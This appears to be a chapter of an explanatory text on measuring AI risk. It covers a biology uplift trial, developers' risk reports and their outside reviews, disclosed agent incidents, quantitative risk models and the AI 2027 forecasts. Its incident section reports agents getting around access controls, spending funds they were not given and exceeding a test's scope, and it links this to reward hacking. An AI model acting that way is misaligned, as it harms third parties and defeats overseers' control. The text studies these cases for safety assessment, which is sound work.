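Researchers can partly check whether an AI system has a dangerous capability by testing it. But a test covers one system under particular conditions, while warnings are usually about later systems and how people will use them. For example, a model's high score on a biology exam is several steps away from a biological attack. First, the model's knowledge would have to help an untrained person in a real laboratory.

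### Safeguards without proof

By mid-2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. AI companies had promised extra protections for any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. A written test can't show whether a model could do that, so the companies had to decide whether to add the protections without knowing if they were needed.

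In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it had not concluded that it was. In July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

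An unnecessary filter blocks some legitimate biologists and uses some computing power, while leaving out a necessary one could contribute to many deaths. It was therefore reasonable to add the filters before anyone had proved the danger. But people who hear that a company has "activated" biological safeguards can easily conclude that the model was found to be dangerous.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave a stronger reason in an October 2026 post replying to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. *Uplift* is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Amodei was defending his company's safety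 record, and outsiders would need to know the size of the effect to judge how concerning the results are.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind found much less uplift, though with older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies normally put on dangerous biology.

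The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small amounts of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 sessions of four hours each, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

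The main measure of success was completing the three middle tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

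AI may have helped with smaller parts of the work. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and all but one of these were completed by more people with AI than without. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical such task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

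The models' exam results had suggested a larger effect. In the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful than they had at first, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

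Biologists, other specialists and superforecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. Before the results were known, they predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Such a trial is easy to misreport because three similar phrases mean different things. "No evidence of harm" means only that nobody has found any, perhaps because nobody looked. "Evidence of no harm" requires a test that would probably have detected the harm if it existed. "Cannot rule out" means the harm is still compatible with what researchers have observed.

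The trial's main result is closest to the first phrase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, a difference that a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial was much less sensitive than planned. A trial like this would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence against a doubling.

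A news report could truthfully say either that the trial found no significant benefit from AI or that it could not rule out a doubling of success. It would be better to report the interval, because no trial could rule out a tiny amount of help, so "cannot rule out" tells readers little without a number. At the upper end of this interval, AI would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%. Whether that would be dangerous also depends on how many people would try and what each success could do.

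The laboratory work was easier than an attacker's in some ways, because the participants didn't have to find equipment or order materials without attracting attention, and they worked on simplified, separate tasks. It was harder in other ways, because they had only four hours of training in using AI, could work only during the sessions, and couldn't ask another person for help. AI might also be more useful to a trained biologist, who can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

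The trial's result also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Wrong DNA sequences limited how useful the models were in 2025, and even before the result came out, developers had built specialised biology systems that made fewer such errors. Users are also becoming more skilled. A clearly positive result would have stayed informative for longer, because if a 2025 model had helped novices a lot, a more capable successor without filters could reasonably be expected to help as much. A null result has to be checked again after each major improvement in the models.

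### A risk report and its reviewers

Uplift trials concern people who want to cause harm. To assess whether an AI system might cause harm that nobody asked for, developers also have to consider how it behaves when it has access to important systems. A system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. Some developers now publish *risk reports*, which argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their own models are. In Anthropic's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

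Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July and rates this risk as low. Its argument has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't get around the oversight Anthropic relies on to notice misbehaviour. Others are that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch many kinds of dangerous behaviour before they caused a catastrophe.

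Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Months of records without sabotage are good evidence that a model isn't sabotaging anything if it can't hide what it is doing, but a model that can hide sabotage might leave equally clean records. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

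Models also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left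 out of the public version, which made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but the reason it is low matters more, because it affects whether the risk will stay low. If good safeguards would stop a capable and misaligned model, the risk may stay low for the next model too. If the risk is low mainly because current models aren't capable enough, each improvement in capability weakens the case that it is low. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would omit the reason.

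Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of the report, so they could criticise the argument but not check the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

METR also reached mixed conclusions when it reviewed another part of Anthropic's reports, on AI that automates research. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence from other sources because it found the report's own evidence inadequate. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the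 July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What incident records establish

Incidents show what AI systems have done outside tests of whether they would misbehave. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first cases OpenAI released under its new disclosure rules in September. By 16 October the page listed 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June.

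In one case that OpenAI rated as critical, a government website refused an agent's request, and the agent got around the access controls to download 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete its task. Both agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and questioned whether their actions were allowed or ethical. The second agent decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

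These cases show that AI agents sometimes break rules on real systems without being told to reach a goal "at all costs". They are also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, which gave sensible moral reasons for not harming people, because the two agents also recognised a moral problem but went ahead anyway. Neither case shows an agent trying to gain lasting power over people, since both agents seem to have overstepped limits to finish a task. Someone worried about loss of control could reasonably become more worried after reading about them, but the cases are weak evidence about whether AI would ever try to disempower humanity or could succeed.

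Incidents can also provide clues about causes. In an essay quoted by Forlini, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that the Hugging Face intrusion may have happened because earlier training rewarded cheating. When an automated grader fails to detect that a model has cheated, the model gets a high score and becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, another AI model was grading the agent's work and didn't consistently flag the behaviour. If Bengio is right, better grading should reduce such incidents, and anyone can check this if companies keep publishing incident reports.

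OpenAI's list can't show how common the behaviour is, because it doesn't count the occasions on which an agent could have misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) comes closer to giving a rate. It examines 43 runs in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. In nine runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because there were so few runs, the 95% margin of error is wide, from about 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to that task under those conditions, so it would be wrong to report that the model misbehaves a fifth of the time.

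Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have had internet access. It later found the fourth in a set of records that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar or worse severity.

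Dividing three incidents by 141,000 gives one in 47,000, and dividing four by 481 million gives one in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate at which the models misbehave when they have the chance. The first stage of the search passed on only about 2% of the 481 million records for closer review, because the rest showed too few signs of internet access. Adding records from situations where an incident could hardly happen lowers the rate without making the models safer. Claude did the closer review, so the result also depends partly on how well Anthropic's model recognises misconduct by Anthropic's models.

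### Selective disclosure

The number of published incidents depends on how hard a company looks and what it decides to publish. The four incidents OpenAI added in mid-October all happened in June, but the company learned of three of them only in August or September. Cases may be concentrated in May and June because its models behaved worse then, or because its investigators have searched those months more thoroughly. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, so a fall in incidents might come from that change rather than from better behaviour by the models.

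Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive expected further disclosures but none as severe as the cases already public. Outsiders can't check this until the other cases are published. A company with no published incidents doesn't necessarily have safer models than OpenAI, since it may not have looked for any. Ranking companies by their published incidents would penalize those that search carefully and report honestly.

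Giving outside reviewers access helps only partly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself thinks can be interpreted in several ways. METR did have the right to disclose that the redactions affected evidence important to its conclusions. After an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

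### From nuclear plants to AI

Tests and incidents provide evidence about separate parts of a risk. A *risk model* combines these parts in an explicit chain or network of steps, with an estimate for each step. Carlsmith's six-step chain is a simple example. Engineers use a more thorough method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, which became prominent in the Apollo programme and is now common in the nuclear industry. For a nuclear plant, they identify the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. This also shows where an extra safety measure would help most.

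Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for AI. It works roughly as follows:

1. Assessors go through the aspects of an AI system that could create a hazard, such as what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. A systematic list makes them less likely to consider only the dangers that people already talk about.
2. They trace the paths by which each hazard could harm society. For biological weapons, one path might lead from knowledge of virology to useful advice, a working weapon and an outbreak.
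3. They estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, using evidence from tests and elsewhere. They record the assumptions behind each estimate.
4. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card, which decision-makers can compare with the level of risk they are willing to accept.

In the third step, assessors choose broad bands instead of exact figures. A band might cover a factor of ten, such as a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. When the data are not precise enough to support a figure such as 0.04%, giving one would overstate what assessors know. For an unprecedented harm, however, choosing a band is still a subjective judgment of probability.

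Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers can break a power system down into parts such as generators and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the results, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts this way. An AI system may also fail in new ways that assessors haven't identified. Any failure they overlook adds nothing to the total, so an incomplete list makes the system look safer than it is. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving ample room in the estimate for such surprises, but nobody can calculate how much is enough.

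### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to model than biological weapons because criminals carry them out frequently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate how much harm AI adds to a particular kind of attack. Analysts first set a baseline using attackers who use little or no AI. They estimate how many times a year each attacker tries, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

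The analysts then look for measures of what AI can do, such as scores on a hacking test. They ask experts how a given score would change each number in the model. A score might mean, for example, that attackers are twice as likely to get past the first stage. These judgements are the weakest step in getting from a test score to an estimate of harm. Hong and colleagues found that experts had overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and experts could be equally wrong about hackers.

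Because the experts are uncertain, the method represents each of their estimates as a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that gives analysts a middle value and a range. This technique, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, reflects the experts' uncertainty in the answer, but it can't correct ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place.

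*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to several attack scenarios and estimates the risk as expected losses in dollars per year. The AI systems available at the time increased expected losses in nearly all of the scenarios. The largest increase was in a phishing scenario, partly because AI can gather information about a victim and write a personal email. More capable AI increased the losses further. These results are estimates by human experts and by AI models simulating experts, not measurements of attacks. If the AI models learned from the same articles as the human experts, agreement between them would add little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

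### An invented example

A small calculation shows how uncertainty in each part of a risk model affects the answer. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how many people untrained attackers would kill with biological weapons each year. The numbers below are invented except for the uplift, which is the rounded estimate from the laboratory trial for a typical task.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
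| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Success rate without AI | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 0.05 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Uplift: AI multiplies the success rate by | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 0.035 | 28 | 20,800 |

With the middle values, AI raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.14%, and the expected deaths are

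2 × 0.0014 × 10,000 = 28 per year.

The low and high columns exaggerate the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are unrelated, and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a Monte Carlo simulation would give a 90% range from about 0.7 to 1,000 deaths per year. The average would be about 300, roughly ten times the middle value of 28, because a few runs have very high death tolls. An analyst could report either figure from the same model, so readers need to know whether they are seeing the average or the middle value.

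A better trial would hardly narrow the range of estimated deaths. Even if researchers established that the uplift was exactly 1.4, the simulation would still give about 0.8 to 960 deaths per year, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the number of attempts, the chance of success without AI and the number of deaths. Finding out whether AI makes the danger 1.4 or 2.6 times as large is useful for deciding on safeguards, but a trial can't establish how large the danger is without AI.

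Nor does an uplift of 1.4 on one task have to mean an uplift of 1.4 for an attack. If an attack required five such tasks and AI helped equally with each of them, independently, the total uplift would be

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4,

and the middle estimate would rise to about 108 deaths per year. On the other hand, AI might be no help at all with the hardest part, such as getting the materials. It could also increase the number of attempts by making people believe they could succeed, which a trial with volunteers who have no wish to hurt anyone can't measure.

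## Scenarios written by experts: the case of AI 2027

Unlike a risk model, which can estimate expected deaths, a scenario can describe how a disaster would unfold and how companies and governments would respond along the way. The International AI Safety Report includes four scenarios for 2030, each only a few sentences long and none of them the official prediction. A government can use the four together to check whether a plan would work in very different futures.

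*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story in great detail. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In 2027 these systems take over the company's programming, then the rest of its research, and become superintelligent. The story has a "race" ending, in which AI kills humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the company pauses in time and people stay in control.

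Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on AI 2027 at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks, so it is a good case for studying what a scenario can show and what happens when the public hears about one.

### Writing the story

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then added a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same situation. Having two endings therefore doesn't mean they are equally likely.

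The plot of AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play the companies and governments involved. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI and in its governance. Some saw only parts of the text, and commenting did not imply agreement. The team also published five research supplements, one containing a computer model of when AI would automate programming. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the story to make it more engaging.

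### Why details make a story less probable

Every detail a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true, just as each step in Carlsmith's chain lowers the total. Suppose a reader puts a 30% chance on AI automating a leading company's programming in 2027. If the story adds three details, each with a 60% chance given everything before it, the probability of the whole story is

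0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.065.

Yet details often make a story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations would happen that year. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the break that they might not have thought of themselves.

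*AI 2027* can have the same effect on its readers. Someone who finds it hard to imagine how people could lose control of AI can follow the story step by step and come away thinking that such a loss of control is likely. The story is useful because it shows one way this could happen, but that route is one of many and has a low probability.

A wrong detail in a scenario doesn't necessarily undermine its main claim. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but by early 2026 the team judged that the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. The story can therefore no longer come true as written, but its main claim, that AI could soon automate AI research, doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Readers have to work out which details the main claim does depend on.

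The drafting method also tends to make the story too fast. In a blog post about the scenario's reception, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the team discusses a reader's alternative story in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay AI. If each such shock has a 30% chance, a writer who always picks the likelier outcome will leave all of them out. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

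1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66.

The shocks aren't independent, since a war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too. The true figure is therefore somewhat lower. Still, the dates in a scenario where nothing unexpected goes wrong are likely to be too early.

### The defence of being specific

Kokotajlo and colleagues knew they were describing only one of many possible futures. They defend the detail by arguing that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and that concrete predictions let people find out years later who was right. Writing out the whole story also made them notice questions they had missed. They compare the exercise to US military war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

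Some of their claims are easy to check. They expect only 4% of Americans to name AI in 2027 when the polling company Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. They also invited sceptics to bet against them. One sceptic bet $100 that no "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms human programmers, would arrive by the end of 2028. Another, Jan Kulveit, agreed to pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate as a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and to receive $100 if it doesn't. This bet makes financial sense for Kulveit only if he is at least 89% confident that he will win (800 ÷ 900).

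Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was a good one. More than a year before ChatGPT, he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping American controls on chip exports, though he also got many things wrong. But that scenario mostly extended existing trends. *AI 2027* extends trends for about two years and then describes AI improving itself, for which there are no trends to extend.

This limits the defence. People can check the early chapters in time to learn from them, but those chapters are mostly about test scores, revenue and data centres. The most important claims are about what a superintelligent AI would want and whether anyone could stop it, and accurate revenue forecasts provide almost no evidence about either.

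### A physicist reads the code

The supporting model made the date of 2027 look like the result of a calculation. In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of the model, based on reading its code.

The model estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. One version starts from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. In early 2025, AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Each forecaster chose the task length AI would have to reach to count as a superhuman coder; one chose six weeks and another ten years.

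The forecasters put about 40% of their probability on a curve where each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. Since the first doubling takes four and a half months, all the doublings together take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches tasks of *infinite* length in less than four years. The date is the same whether AI starts with 15-minute tasks or with tasks lasting a billionth of a second, so the starting level, which is the main thing researchers had measured, has little effect on when the curve takes off. The 10% is crucial, but the original model treated it as an exact number and gave little justification for it.

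The forecasters expected the doublings to speed up partly because they thought that a person who can manage a week-long project needs relatively few new skills to manage a year-long one. The physicist doubted that this holds for AI, because there are fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from. He also showed that another curve with three adjustable numbers fitted METR's eleven data points about as well, so those points don't show which curve is better. The first curve predicted infinite task lengths by 2030, while the other predicted tasks of a few months.

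The forecasters preferred a second version of the model, which starts from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen instead. The fitted curve gave a likely range from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas one forecaster's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The team had also publicly shared a graph that didn't come from either version.

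Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland conceded that the graph misrepresented their model, withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating progress and agreed to explain the RE-Bench adjustment more clearly. They paid the physicist $500 for finding the mistakes. The AI Futures Project had already admitted to another critic, in its post on the scenario's reception, that its version of the accelerating curve was "quick-and-dirty".

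The AI 2027 team maintained that its model was still useful. They argued that forecasters sometimes have to estimate important things for which no data exist, and that it is reasonable to correct a fitted curve when there is good reason to think it is wrong. They called their model the "least bad" one and challenged others to build a better one. An updated version still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

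Anyone who has to plan for AI needs some forecast, and refusing to build a model only hides the guesswork. But even the best available model can be too weak to support predicting a particular year. The physicist showed that the date came mainly from the forecasters' judgment, so it deserves the weight of an informed opinion.

### The most likely year and the middle year

When AI 2027 was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events of the story (the *mode* of their forecasts). Their *medians*, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of those events, were later, so they did not expect the events to happen by 2027.

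Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some powerful AI system:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 14% | 39% |
| 2029 | 10% | 49% |
| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| 2031–2040 | 28% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the system won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median is 2030. The two differ because the forecast is *skewed*: the system can't arrive much earlier than 2027, but it could arrive decades later. A forecaster who reports the mode one year and the median the next year will seem to have delayed her prediction by three years, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

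Alexander acknowledged the difference at launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five possible futures.

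The title was still AI 2027. Far more people saw it than read a blog post about median forecasts, and many took it as a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their medians were later.

### "Delays timeline"

Around the turn of the year, the group released a new model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror's was "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity".

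The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which identified three mistakes in articles about the forecasts. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the mode of the old forecast with new dates based on medians. Others attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though these used Lifland's numbers.

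The forecasts had moved later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2028. In January 2026, it was December 2030, about two and a half years later. Over the same period, Lifland's median moved back about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, partly because of corrections to the earlier model. Comparing the story's 2027 with Lifland's new median would give a delay of about eight years, but neither forecaster had moved his median that far.

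The newspapers were right about the direction of the change in dates but wrong about its size. Their mention of the end of humanity was more misleading. The revised dates were for AI reaching certain abilities, so a forecast of highly capable AI in 2030 is not a forecast of when humanity will end. Even in the story, what happens after AI reaches those abilities depends on people's decisions.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median "wrong, but tricky", because it hadn't shown its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. A journalist working from a story called *AI 2027* and a new chart of later dates would have had to search for the numbers needed for a fair comparison. Putting the median next to the title from the start would have been the simplest way to prevent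 this.

### Grading the first year

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's scenario with what happened in 2025. For each numerical prediction, it calculates the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means that events were taking twice as long as predicted. The overall figure was about 65%.

Some predictions were close. AI 2027 put OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion a year, and it reached about $20 billion. Others were far off. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. Most of the descriptions without numbers were accurate, such as AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice. The group admits that some of these were easy to predict, and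 that one passage was already true when it was published.

The 65% figure depends on how the group combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group first averaged within each category. Without that step, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. The group's choice was sensible and gave the least flattering of the three figures, but a headline could have used any of them.

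An outside check in autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had been more favourable, finding that the predictions for the middle of that year were only about a month late. The blog Second Thoughts was more critical of the group's grade, noting that by the group's own estimate, the speed-up of AI research by AI had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The 65% came mainly from measures such as test scores and data centres. This is a serious objection, because the rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. The group replied that companies' revenue, which is some indication of AI's usefulness in the real world, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

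If events kept moving at 65% of the story's speed, AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. No one could have made such a correction to a vague warning that powerful AI is coming "soon". The grade is therefore good evidence for the authors' claim that concrete stories are useful, even though it showed that events were behind this story's schedule.

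### Earlier again

The forecasts then moved back towards 2027. The table shows each man's median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

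The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could do was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut the task length AI would need to reach from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. The new median doesn't show how much of the change came from METR's data and how much from his impression of that model.

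By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put reality at 70–90% of the story's speed. They also tried a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, that the *extra* speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings:

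log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The weak point of this calculation is its starting value, because choosing between two imperfect estimates moves the date by 20 months. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, and starting from that figure gives September 2027. METR had measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part in its study. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

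### The forecast of November 2026

The group's forecasts changed abruptly in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

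The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic has an internal index that combines its models' scores on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

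METR then guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress is faster because of AI by a factor of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that this puts AI's effect on research about five months *ahead* of their story.

The estimate depends on how researchers analyse the scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Using 1.4 in the formula reduces AI's contribution from 1.7 to about 1.3. It is also unclear how far the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

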